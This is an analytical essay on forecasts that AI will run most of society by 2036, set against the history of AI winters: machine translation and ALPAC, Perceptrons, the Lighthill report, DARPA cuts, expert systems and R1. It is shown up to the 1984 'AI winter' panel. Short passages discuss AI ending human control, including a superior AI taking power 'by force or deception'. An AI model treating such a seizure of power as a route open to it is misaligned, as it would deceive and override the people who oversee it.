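# Will AI run most of society within a decade? The forecasts and the argument from AI winters

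## What is predicted, and how the argument from AI winters runs

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence to direct most of the work and decisions of companies, governments and other institutions by the mid-2030s. Sceptics reply that AI researchers have promised too much before. In the 1970s, and again from the late 1980s, results fell far short of hopes and funders withdrew. Researchers call such a period an AI winter, meaning several years in which funding and interest fall sharply after disappointing results. The two sides disagree about how much to discount today's timelines because of that history.

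The systems at issue are built on large language models, which are neural networks, or mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers run huge amounts of text through a model and adjust the values so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, so that it can answer a question or write a program on request.

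A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model plus tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's ordering system. The model outputs an action, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished or the software stops the loop, so a person can state a goal once without directing each step.

### The strong forecast and its opponents

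In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked Elon Musk to describe the world of 2036. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, which now builds AI models as well as rockets. In *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he guesses that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years. He expects that by 2036, barring a world war, goods will be so plentiful that money will not matter. Beddoes asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control by then. "I think it is unlikely" that they would be, he said, adding that it is hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of something far more intelligent than they are.

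Given the remark about chimpanzees, Musk most likely meant that continued human control is unlikely. He gave no numerical probability, and the interviewer supplied the ten years. Some later versions were more definite. The Economist released a ten-minute cut on 23 July, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), with a full title that omits "unlikely" and has humans no longer in control in ten years. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported a prediction that bots would be in charge of the world by 2036. But The Economist's article, *Elon Musk's vision of the future*, has him contending that AI will control almost everything "eventually", with no year. The spoken answer is the version to judge in 2036.

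Musk had made related claims with looser dates. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported him saying that the idea of humans managing an economy would come to seem quaint. That November, he predicted that work would become optional and money irrelevant in ten to twenty years, as reported in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be* (Rogelberg, 2025). Eight months later, he put the end of money at the low end of that range. The Economist remarks that his optimism serves his own interests, which is fair but doesn't settle whether he is right.

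*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opens with a prediction that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. It presents a story, with dates, of how this might happen. Its five authors, one of them a former OpenAI researcher, drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* misled some readers, and in November 2025 its authors added a note. 2027 was their modal (single likeliest) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people). Their medians, the years by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were somewhat later, because AGI could not arrive much before the likeliest year but could arrive long after it. So if 2028 passes without AGI, that would not refute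 their forecast, and the prediction about the decade runs to 2035.

The opposing view is that AI will spread over decades, as earlier technologies did. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Belshaw, in *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario*, quotes a version in which even true AGI takes decades to spread through the economy because of integration costs, regulation, security worries, training and the messiness of real workplaces.

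The investor Ruchir Sharma argues from history in a *Foreign Affairs* essay of October 2026, which Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) presents in Chinese. Steam and electricity reached their full potential only when railways, roads and power grids existed, decades after the inventions came into use. Companies could buy computers from the 1950s, but computers did not clearly lift growth until the internet connected them in the 1990s. Sharma writes that, by many measures, AI has already spread faster and further than any innovation since the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks the productivity gains may take decades to appear.

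### Advising, working and orchestrating

People can mean any of three things when they talk about AI "running" things. In a company's purchasing department, for example, AI might advise by comparing suppliers, leaving a buyer to pick one. It might do work that people assign, so that when the buyer decides to reorder steel, an agent requests quotes, drafts the contract and places the order. Or it might orchestrate, meaning it sets tasks, allocates resources and makes binding decisions. It would then divide up the department's budget and commit the company to contracts without needing anyone's approval first.

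Some cases are hard to classify. If a manager signs two hundred AI recommendations a day and has never refused one, the AI holds the authority in practice. A bank's fraud filter can freeze a card without asking anyone, so it makes binding decisions, but people set its purpose and can switch it off, and hardly anyone would say that it orchestrates the bank. Such cases are easier to judge by taking one kind of decision at a time and asking who sets the goal, whose choice takes effect, and whether anyone could realistically reverse it.

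Forecasts shift from one of these arrangements to another. In The Economist's interview, Musk says that AI will be able to do any job better than any person, very soon for work at a computer and later, through humanoid robots, for physical work. A little later in the interview, he says work will be optional, like growing your own vegetables. Later still, while discussing his voting control over SpaceX, he mentions a time when AI is so smart that it is in charge. These claims about ability, employment and authority are connected only by an assumption that the most intelligent party ends up in command.

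That may hold between species. Inside a ministry or a company, a brilliant subordinate can remain a subordinate for decades, because authority there depends on law, ownership and other people's consent. (An AI far beyond human ability might pay no attention to any of that, which is presumably the point of the chimpanzees. But then the forecast is about a seizure of power, and its defenders should say so.)

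*AI 2027* opens by predicting that AI's impact will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, but AI could have that impact while people still made every binding decision. In the scenario for 2025, AI still does work that people assign. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe coding agents that are no longer "mere assistants" and function more like employees, taking instructions through workplace chat programs and making substantial changes to code on their own.

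"Most of society" is just as vague, and a forecast that uses it cannot be proved wrong until someone defines the phrase as a quantity. Some possible quantities follow.

| What to measure | "Most" would mean | Degree of involvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working time | AI does over half of the tasks that people did for pay in 2026, weighted by hours | Assigned work |
| Decisions about people | Over half of decisions on hiring, credit and public benefits take effect without a person examining the case | Orchestration in limited fields |
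| Money | AI allocates over half of company and government spending without case-by-case approval | Orchestration |
| Institutions | In over half of large employers and public agencies, AI sets the yearly budget and assigns the staff's work | Orchestration |

A plain count of decisions would be useless, because spam filters and advertising auctions make enormous numbers of trivial decisions every second, and software may well have held a majority by that count for years. This is why decisions are weighted by the hours, money or people affected. A usable forecast also has to specify a place and a deadline. The place matters because the United States could cross one of these thresholds long before the world does. For Musk's forecast, the end of 2036 is a suitable deadline.

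The strong forecast, read literally, is about money and institutions. AI could reach the threshold for working time with little change in who makes decisions. It could also allocate budgets while people still did most of the physical work, though that would be stranger.

### What the strong forecast needs

For AI to pass the test for money or institutions by the end of 2036, five conditions have to hold.

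To run an institution, AI has to be capable of the planning, bargaining and judgement involved, as well as the separate tasks inside it. Farms, hospitals and building sites also need machines that can move things. Musk agreed with Beddoes that humanoid robots are not ready yet, and he named electricity and chips as the current limits on AI itself.

A system that succeeds nine times in ten may be a useful assistant, but it is too unreliable to manage an organization's money. Small error rates also compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never catches its own mistakes, completes a hundred-step task without error only about 37% of the time. *AI 2027* describes the agents of mid-2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice.

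To adopt AI, institutions have to buy the systems and change their routines to use them. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected that the first general-purpose agents would have difficulty gaining wide use, though many companies would find ways to fit some agents into their work.

For AI to run most of society, boards, legislatures and courts have to let its decisions bind without human approval, or else lose the power to prevent it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports that the venture investor Vinod Khosla, hardly an AI sceptic, thinks money will cease to matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits". Khosla was talking about sharing wealth, but AI's authority to make decisions likewise depends on what people allow as well as on what it can do. When Beddoes suggested that frightened voters might try to stop the technology or nationalise it, Musk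 conceded a "bumpy road".

For AI to run most of society within a decade, money, chips, electricity and research have to keep coming without a long interruption. A war, a legal halt or a financial crash could cause one.

The chance of the whole forecast is the chance of capability, times the chance of reliability given capability, times the chance of adoption given both, and so on through all five steps. For example, 80% at each step gives about 33% overall, and 90% gives about 59%. This method is easy to abuse, because anyone can make a forecast look unlikely by adding steps. The steps also make one another more likely. A very capable system would probably help engineers make it reliable, and a reliable one would find buyers sooner, so multiplying five estimates made without assuming the earlier steps had succeeded gives a number that is too low. If AI took control by force or deception,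 it would not need anyone's consent, and the step about authority would be quite different.

The view that technologies take decades to spread is mainly an attack on adoption. The argument from AI winters is an attack on continuity.

### The argument from AI winters

People often object that we have seen technology hype cycles before. A hype cycle is the claimed pattern in which expectations of a technology rise too high, collapse, and recover as its real uses become clear. *Beyond the AI hype*, by the European policy institute CFG, lists this objection among the most common questions and remarks about AI's potential that the institute hears from policymakers and colleagues. The forum post *The prospect of an AI winter* finds "something of a precedent" in the earlier winters and in the predictions that preceded them, such as Herbert Simon's in 1965 that within twenty years machines would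 do any work a person can do.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Past surges of expectation about AI ended in funding collapses.
2. The present surge is of the same kind.
3. A collapse is therefore likely.
4. A collapse would push institutional change beyond ten years.

If all four premises hold, AI will probably not be running most of society by 2036. Someone could accept all of them and still expect AI to be in charge by 2060, because the conclusion is only about the date. The argument is also separate from the view that technologies spread slowly, since AI could take decades to spread without a crash, and a crash could come during very fast adoption.

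Checking whether past surges ended in collapse requires historical records of budgets, cancelled contracts, numbers of researchers, and the reasons funders gave at the time. It also matters whether anyone has counted the surges that did not end badly, as studies of hype cycles try to do for technologies in general.

The claim that the current boom resembles earlier ones is harder to assess, since any two booms have something in common. For the argument to hold, the current boom must share whatever ended the earlier ones. If they ended because systems worked in demonstrations but failed outside them, the relevant evidence is trends in capability and measurements from workplaces. If they ended because they depended on a few impatient funders, the relevant evidence is who is paying now and what customers spend. Forecasters call this choosing a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough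 to the present one to predict from.

A forecast can start from the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurred within the reference class, and then be adjusted up or down using current market data. A forecast of collapse also needs a date. According to the Tom's Guide article *Gary Gensler warns the AI bubble is likely to burst*, Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2021 to 2025, expects a repricing and a weaker economy before November 2028. He argues that heavy investment in a new technology reaches a plateau and then "retrenches".

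Gensler's precedents are the railways, electricity in the 1920s and the dot-com boom, none of which was an AI winter. People who say "this has happened before" may mean cuts to AI research or busts in infrastructure investment, and the two sets of cases could lead to different conclusions about how likely a collapse is and what follows it.

Assessing the premise about delay requires evidence on how long collapses last and what continues during them. Suppose funding collapsed in late 2028 and stayed low for six years, as long as the first winter, which is usually dated from 1974 to 1980. Funding would recover in late 2034, about two years before Musk's date. Whether two years would be enough depends on how far institutions had adopted AI before the crash and whether they continued adopting it during the crash.

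Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, thinks a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, with unemployment staying high for several years. His forecast does not settle how employers would respond. Short of money, they might cancel their AI projects or use them to replace staff. Sharma, according to Huxiu, expects a crash to thin out some 70,000 AI start-ups while a few survivors continue developing the technology. The most direct evidence on this premise is what firms and public bodies did with railways, electricity and the internet after those busts, and what happened to AI in its two winters.

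## Historical case: machine translation, the Lighthill report and the cuts of 1966 to 1974

The first large cut to AI funding came in 1966 and affected only one branch of the field, machine translation, though most accounts date the first AI winter from 1974. Over the following decade, the British government and the Pentagon's research agency also reduced their support, each for its own reasons. Whether these cuts amount to one general winter matters because people who argue from the historical record usually count only two winters, which is already a small number to predict from.

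### The Georgetown demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences, spelled in Latin letters, onto cards. An IBM 701 computer read the cards and printed English translations. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the machine translated more than sixty sentences, one every six or seven seconds.

Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who started the project, admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might well be converting meaning between several languages in important fields. Plumb (1954), in The New York Times, reported that IBM's Cuthbert Hurd also expected a computer designed specially for translation within three to five years. Both predictions were for 1959 at the latest.

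The program had a dictionary of 250 Russian words, stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents and some code numbers. Six rules used the codes to choose between equivalents and order the words. For example, the Russian *gyeneral mayor* translates as "major general". The entry for *mayor* had the code 110, which made the machine look back for a word with the code 21. *Gyeneral* had that code, so the machine printed the two words in reverse order. The stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle", and the program used the ending after it to choose between them.

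Hutchins (2004) examined these rules in detail in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* and found that they covered little. The rules used only neighbouring words. None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or had a second clause. With a larger dictionary the program could have handled more chemistry sentences built on the same patterns, but the sentences on other topics, which were the ones that impressed the journalists, relied on codes the linguists had written specifically for the demonstration. When Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, the new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

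Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim was probably to attract funds. If so, he succeeded, because American agencies funded machine translation research for the next ten years, more generously than the results deserved.

### What ALPAC compared

In 1964 the three agencies funding machine translation research, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, obtained a committee of outside experts to advise them. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories led the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), says such research can be funded either because it might be good science or because it might soon save money or meet a practical need. The committee decided that most of the work had been funded for the second reason, so it compared the machines with human translators.

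The US Air Force ran the main machine in service at its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio. It translated about 100,000 Russian words per working day. People then corrected the output, a step called postediting, and assembled the final pages. The cheapest human alternative was the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government office that sent documents to freelancers working at home. The committee estimated what an agency would pay to translate 11 million words of Russian by each method.

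| Method | Estimated cost | Quality, as ALPAC rated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translators on the agency's staff | $440,000 | Good |
| Machine output with postediting | $400,000 | Fair |
| Contract translators | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |
| JPRS freelancers | $240,000 | Fair |
| Machine output without postediting | $80,000 or more | Unsatisfactory |

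So the Air Force was paying about two thirds more than JPRS charged for work of the same grade. The computer accounted for very little of the difference. Postediting and assembling the pages made up over 70% of the machine system's cost. The committee offered its estimates "with diffidence" because it lacked some data, but a fair amount of error would not close the gap.

The machine system was also slow. It took 109 days to return an average document and 44 days to return an urgent one. Most of the delay came from postediting and production, and documents also waited in queues between steps. JPRS guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

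John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, tested the quality of six English translations of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian each rated 144 sentences from them for intelligibility, on a scale from 1 to 9. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could work out the general idea only after considerable study. Eighteen people who read scientific Russian well also rated the sentences, and their ratings separated the translations in much the same way.

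In a separate test that ALPAC cites, people reading physics in raw machine translation were 21% slower than people reading a human version, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Postediting narrowed the gaps to 11% in speed and 13% in comprehension.

The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It also found no shortage of translators. JPRS had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Victor Yngve, who led the translation research at MIT, said that the work had hit a "semantic barrier" because a machine would need to understand what it was translating. He still believed that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but he thought nobody could predict when.

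### What happened to the money

ALPAC counted about $20 million of government spending on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, estimates that spending on American machine translation research was closer to $12–13 million, because the total included other linguistics research and, he suspects, a good deal of computer equipment.

Pierce's committee wanted agencies to keep paying for research on language and computers. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the science policy committee that had reviewed the report, quoted a statement by Pierce in a letter printed with it. Pierce proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language using computers. By his committee's count, the agencies had been spending an average of about $2 million a year. Brooks explained that the statement had been requested for fear that the report,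 read on its own, might lead funders to end support for computational linguistics as well.

The fear was reasonable. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and that researchers came to regard interest in it as almost shameful. In his shorter history in *Machine Translation*, he writes that most research funding stopped for about a decade. The two accounts are compatible if American government money took longer to return than research did elsewhere.

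The ALPAC report sped up and publicised a decline that had already started. Air Force spending on machine translation rose to $1.5 million in the fiscal year 1959 and fell to $561,000 by 1962, though it jumped above $2 million in 1964. Government-funded projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962. Georgetown's project received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

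Hutchins has two serious complaints about the committee's method. First, it called the polished sentences of 1954 more readable than the output of later systems, even though linguists had built the 1954 program around those sentences and the later systems were translating ordinary, previously unseen articles. Second, it considered only the American government's need to read Russian and ignored how businesses and other countries might use translation. He still agrees that the translations were too poor to justify the spending.

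The funding cut seems more likely to have stopped spending on something that could not yet work than to have delayed the technology. Work continued in Europe and Japan, but nobody there produced good automatic translation of general text in the next decade either. Researchers mostly lacked knowledge, as Yngve had said, and they would have lacked it even with full budgets. But funding is how people acquire knowledge, so the lack of knowledge is hard to separate entirely from the lack of money.

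### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed them in the 1950s with money from the US Navy. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

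Such a device cannot perform some simple tasks, however long anyone trains it. The usual example is XOR ("exclusive or"), whose output should be on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Let the weights be *a* and *b*, the threshold be *t*, and each input be 0 or 1.

- With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the perceptron must stay off, so *t* cannot be negative.
- With only the first input at 1, it must switch on, so *a* is greater than *t*.
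- With only the second input at 1, it must switch on, so *b* is greater than *t*.
- With both inputs at 1, it must stay off, so *a* + *b* is at most *t*.

The two middle conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights satisfies all the conditions.

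Minsky and Papert's theorems went well beyond this. XOR is the smallest case of parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of inputs are on. They proved that a perceptron whose inputs first pass through fixed feature detectors can compute parity only if at least one detector depends on every input. For a large image, that defeats the purpose of combining many small, local detectors.

A network with a second layer of trainable units can compute XOR. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output switches on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more, but they guessed that the extension would prove sterile. Researchers had no good general method of training such networks at the time. The proof about single-layer networks still holds, but the guess was wrong. An effective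 training method became widely known in the 1980s, and today's large language models have dozens of layers or more.

Popular histories often blame the book for ending the funding of neural networks. It probably contributed, but the money was already going to other work. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh notes that the founders of the three leading American AI laboratories all favoured the rival approach, in which programs manipulate symbols by logical rules.

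### Lighthill's survey

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill describes his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion with researchers.

Lighthill sorted the field into three categories, A, B and C. A stood for advanced automation, which *Artificial Intelligence* defines as replacing people with machines for specific industrial, military, mathematical or scientific purposes. C stood for research on the central nervous system, in which scientists used computer models to study brains and behaviour. B stood for "bridge" and "building robots", and covered attempts to connect the other two in a general science of intelligent machines.

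Lighthill approved of automation and brain research, though he thought both had delivered less than their supporters promised. He reported that progress on the bridge between the two was widely felt to be "even more disappointing", as were the reasons offered for attempting it. He expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would become part of psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would give up on the bridge.

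Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that plans by trying out possibilities has to consider every option at the first step, then every option that follows from each of those, and so on. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion (10¹⁰) possible paths, and a computer checking a million paths per second would check them all in under three hours. With twenty steps there are 10²⁰ paths. The same computer would need about three million years, and one a thousand times faster would need about three thousand years.

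This is why programs could succeed with toy blocks on a table and fail in an ordinary room. The remedy is to give the program knowledge that rules out most options early. If it can discard all but two options at each step, twenty steps leave only about a million paths, which take one second to check. But in Lighthill's day people had to write that knowledge by hand for each narrow subject, and he saw no general method that avoided this.

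Theoretical work soon supported his view. In the 1970s, mathematicians were working out which problems are hard for any known method. According to Haigh, AI researchers who applied these mathematical tools found that most of the central problems in planning, learning and reasoning were hard in this sense. This made a single sweeping breakthrough much less likely, though useful programs were still possible, since a method can fail on the worst cases and still do well on the common ones.

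### The replies and the British cuts

The council published the survey as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), with responses from Stuart Sutherland, Roger Needham, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Donald Michie. Michie had an obvious stake because he led the AI work at Edinburgh, the most important British centre. Longuet-Higgins defended the field as a way of understanding the human mind, and introduced the term "cognitive science" in doing so.

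John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, rejected the three categories. He argued that they left no room for studying the mechanisms of intelligence independently of applications and living brains, which he considered the whole idea of AI. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. In May 1973 he, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London.

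McCarthy was right about the categories, but his second reply is weak. Researchers had long known about the combinatorial explosion, but in 1973 they had no way around it that worked outside narrow subjects. Lighthill's forecast for the bridge category has proved less accurate than his diagnosis. Researchers never gave up on general methods, and in May 1997, almost exactly 25 years after Lighthill wrote, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching about 200 million positions per second, guided by a good deal of hand-built chess knowledge.

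Britain then withdrew support from most of its university AI research, but accounts differ on how many departments survived. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard AI textbook that support ended at all but two universities. Others name three where research continued: Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. The accounts may differ partly because "support" can mean either grants from the council or any funding.

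It is also unclear how much the survey contributed to the cuts. According to Haigh, the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, where the staff were already quarrelling badly. If so, officials had at least partly made up their minds before Lighthill started reading, and they used his technical arguments to justify a decision about one troubled department. The arguments could still be right, but this would weaken the usual story that broken promises led to an honest audit, which then led to cuts.

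### Why the Pentagon's agency cut back

American AI depended even more heavily on one source, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford. Haigh describes how ARPA funded well-connected groups without competitive review and without asking for specific results, an arrangement few scientists enjoy now. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, had taught at MIT, sent it a great deal of money and later returned to its faculty.

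Late in 1969 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. The Vietnam War had made many people uneasy about military influence in universities. Congress softened the wording a year later, but officials kept looking for military uses, and in 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. Haigh dates the legislation to 1973, the year many accounts give for the restrictions taking effect. As responsibility for basic research moved towards the National Science Foundation, DARPA's money came with more conditions.

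Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, later recalled that researchers had promised DARPA much more than they delivered. He said they felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. By his account, managers at the agency wanted to teach some of them a lesson.

But DARPA's speech research does not fit this explanation well. In 1971 the agency began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of a thousand words. Harpy, a system at Carnegie Mellon University, met the main targets in 1976, but DARPA declined to fund a follow-on programme. Harpy accepted only a restricted set of sentence forms and ran slowly, so officials may have doubted that it would ever be useful to a pilot or a commander. They could have doubted this without feeling deceived.

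The new rules and the disappointment probably combined to cause the cuts. The requirement to show military usefulness applied to every field the department funded, but it did most harm to those with few results. AI also had few other sponsors because, as Haigh points out, it had produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential in its first decades. If the laboratories had had several large customers, or systems already in daily use, they could have lost ARPA's support with much less damage. This weakens the case as a precedent, because a change in the law on military research is poor evidence of how investors or customers respond to a disappointing product.

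### Whether there was a general winter

In his history of AI, the researcher Nils Nilsson calls the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 a boom. The first AI winter is usually dated from 1974 to 1980, which overlaps with the first half of that period.

Haigh goes further and denies that the winter happened. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year the Lighthill report appeared, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, having grown about 23% a year through what should have been the worst of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978, and by 1978 about one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

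Other evidence also suggests that the field grew in the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for its international conference in 1977, compared with ten pioneers at its founding workshop in 1956. In Google's collection of digitised English books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Its use had stopped growing in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age. In 1979 AI researchers founded an American association.

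Haigh argues that the mismatch arose because a few famous laboratories bore most of the DARPA cuts, and their members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading through many ordinary universities, which had less to lose because they had never received ARPA's big, informal contracts.

His figures measure interest, but a winter is supposed to be a fall in both interest and funding. Joining a society costs little, and someone might join out of curiosity or in the hope of a job. Counts of a phrase in books include several books that attack AI. Annual AI budgets from DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the British council would be much stronger evidence, but Haigh offers none. He grants that researchers at the best-known sites may have suffered. His evidence suggests that there were painful cuts at particular places while the field as a whole kept recruiting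 quickly.

That weakens the first premise of the argument from AI winters, that past surges of expectation ended in funding collapses. Machine translation fits the premise well, since its backers named dates, missed them badly and lost their funding for a long time. British AI fits in part. American AI as a whole fits poorly, because Congress had changed the rules and because the number of people in the field nearly tripled during the supposed collapse. Those people also complicate the last premise, that a collapse would delay everything else, since many of them were already trained and working when funders became generous again in the early 1980s. Haigh does accept the slump that began in the late 1980s, which he calls the real AI winter. If he is right, the record contains only one general winter, which is too few to calculate a useful base rate.

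## Historical case: expert systems and the collapse of 1987 to 1993

The slump of the late 1980s followed a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules engineers had written after interviewing human specialists. Companies bought them hoping to copy what their scarcest employees knew, and some saved money, at least for a few years. The expert systems boom is a closer match for the present one than the AI of the 1970s, which had almost no commercial customers.

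### How R1 worked

The most famous expert system, R1, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a leading manufacturer of minicomputers. DEC let customers choose their own components, so almost every order was different, and someone had to work out which parts were missing and where each one went. DEC tried and failed to write a conventional program for this, then turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University.

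An expert system keeps its knowledge, a set of if-then rules, separate from the program that applies them, which is the inference engine. A working memory holds the facts of the current case. Suppose a customer orders a computer with a disk drive but forgets the controller, the circuit board that operates the drive. Three rules, much simpler than R1's, would complete the order:

1. If a disk drive has no controller, add a controller of the type it needs.
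2. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free one, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has a slot but no cable to its drive, add the cable.

The inference engine checks every rule's conditions against the working memory, carries out one rule whose conditions hold, and repeats. At first only rule 1 applies. Adding the controller makes rule 2 apply, and giving it a slot makes rule 3 apply. After that no rule applies, so the engine stops. The conditions determine the order of the steps, so the programmer doesn't specify it.

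McDermott (1980) gives one of R1's rules, which has five conditions and connects one kind of disk drive to two controllers at once. By June 1980, R1 had 772 rules and descriptions of 420 components. A typical order contained about 90 components, and R1 applied rules roughly a thousand times to process it, using two and a half minutes of computing time.

On average, any of three rules could follow the one R1 had just applied. A program that tried every sequence would have run into the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. R1 mostly avoided this because its rules' conditions were specific enough to pick out a correct next step, so it rarely had to go back and try another. Configuring computers was a narrow enough subject for people to write rules that specific by hand.

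Building R1 took McDermott about eight months. He had five or six days of instruction, read two manuals and wrote a version that could handle the simplest orders. Experts then pointed out mistakes in its output, and he changed the rule responsible for each one or split it in two. In a formal test in late 1979, six experts checked 50 orders and found 12 errors in R1's knowledge. After McDermott corrected the rules, R1 configured the same 50 orders correctly, though this doesn't show how well it would have done on new ones.

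Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) quotes Russell and Norvig's textbook for the usual estimate of R1's value, $40 million a year by 1986. The figure seems to have come from DEC. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that DEC claimed combined savings of more than $40 million for R1, by then known as XCON, and a related system. According to a University of Auckland account, XCON cost DEC many millions of dollars. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the saving at $25 million a year and reports that the system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. R1 was probably well worth having, but any exact figure for its savings deserves little weight.

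### How the boom spread

By 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in operation. The chemical company DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development, and estimated that they saved it $10 million a year. That averages $100,000 per system, a tiny amount compared with R1's savings. R1, which appeared in nearly every magazine article, was an exception among mostly modest tools.

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, the leading promoter of expert systems, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional. His group had built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and then removed its medical rules to leave a "shell" that others could fill with rules about other subjects. Start-ups began selling shells, along with the services of "knowledge engineers" who interviewed experts and wrote the rules. One founder recalled that new companies seemed to appear every week.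 *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985.

Other companies sold Lisp machines. Lisp was the programming language of most AI research, and it ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the time. Two MIT spinoffs, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., built expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold their own versions.

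Governments spent heavily too. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would reason with logical rules and converse in ordinary language. It ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost a little over 50 billion yen, roughly $400 million at the exchange rates of its final year. Its engineers built working parallel computers for logic programs, but never the conversational computer. Few people wanted the machines they did build, because cheaper conventional ones had improved so much.

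Feigenbaum presented the Japanese plan to Americans as a serious economic threat. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. The agency promised Congress direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers became faster. In Britain, the £350 million Alvey programme restored much of the support that the government had withdrawn after Lighthill's report.

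### The panel of 1984

In August 1984, near the height of the boom, a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's annual conference in Austin, Texas, made the term "AI winter" widely known. Secondary accounts disagree about who spoke, and some credit Marvin Minsky with warning of such a winter. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), shows that he was not on the panel. According to an Alicia Patterson Foundation account, he did address an auditorium at the same conference, which may explain the confusion.

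Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote R1) chaired the panel. He asked the audience to imagine that within five years the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, Japan would give up, every start-up would fail and researchers would rename their projects to hide any connection with AI. He said "some" already called this an AI winter, by analogy with nuclear winter. He thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was very likely.

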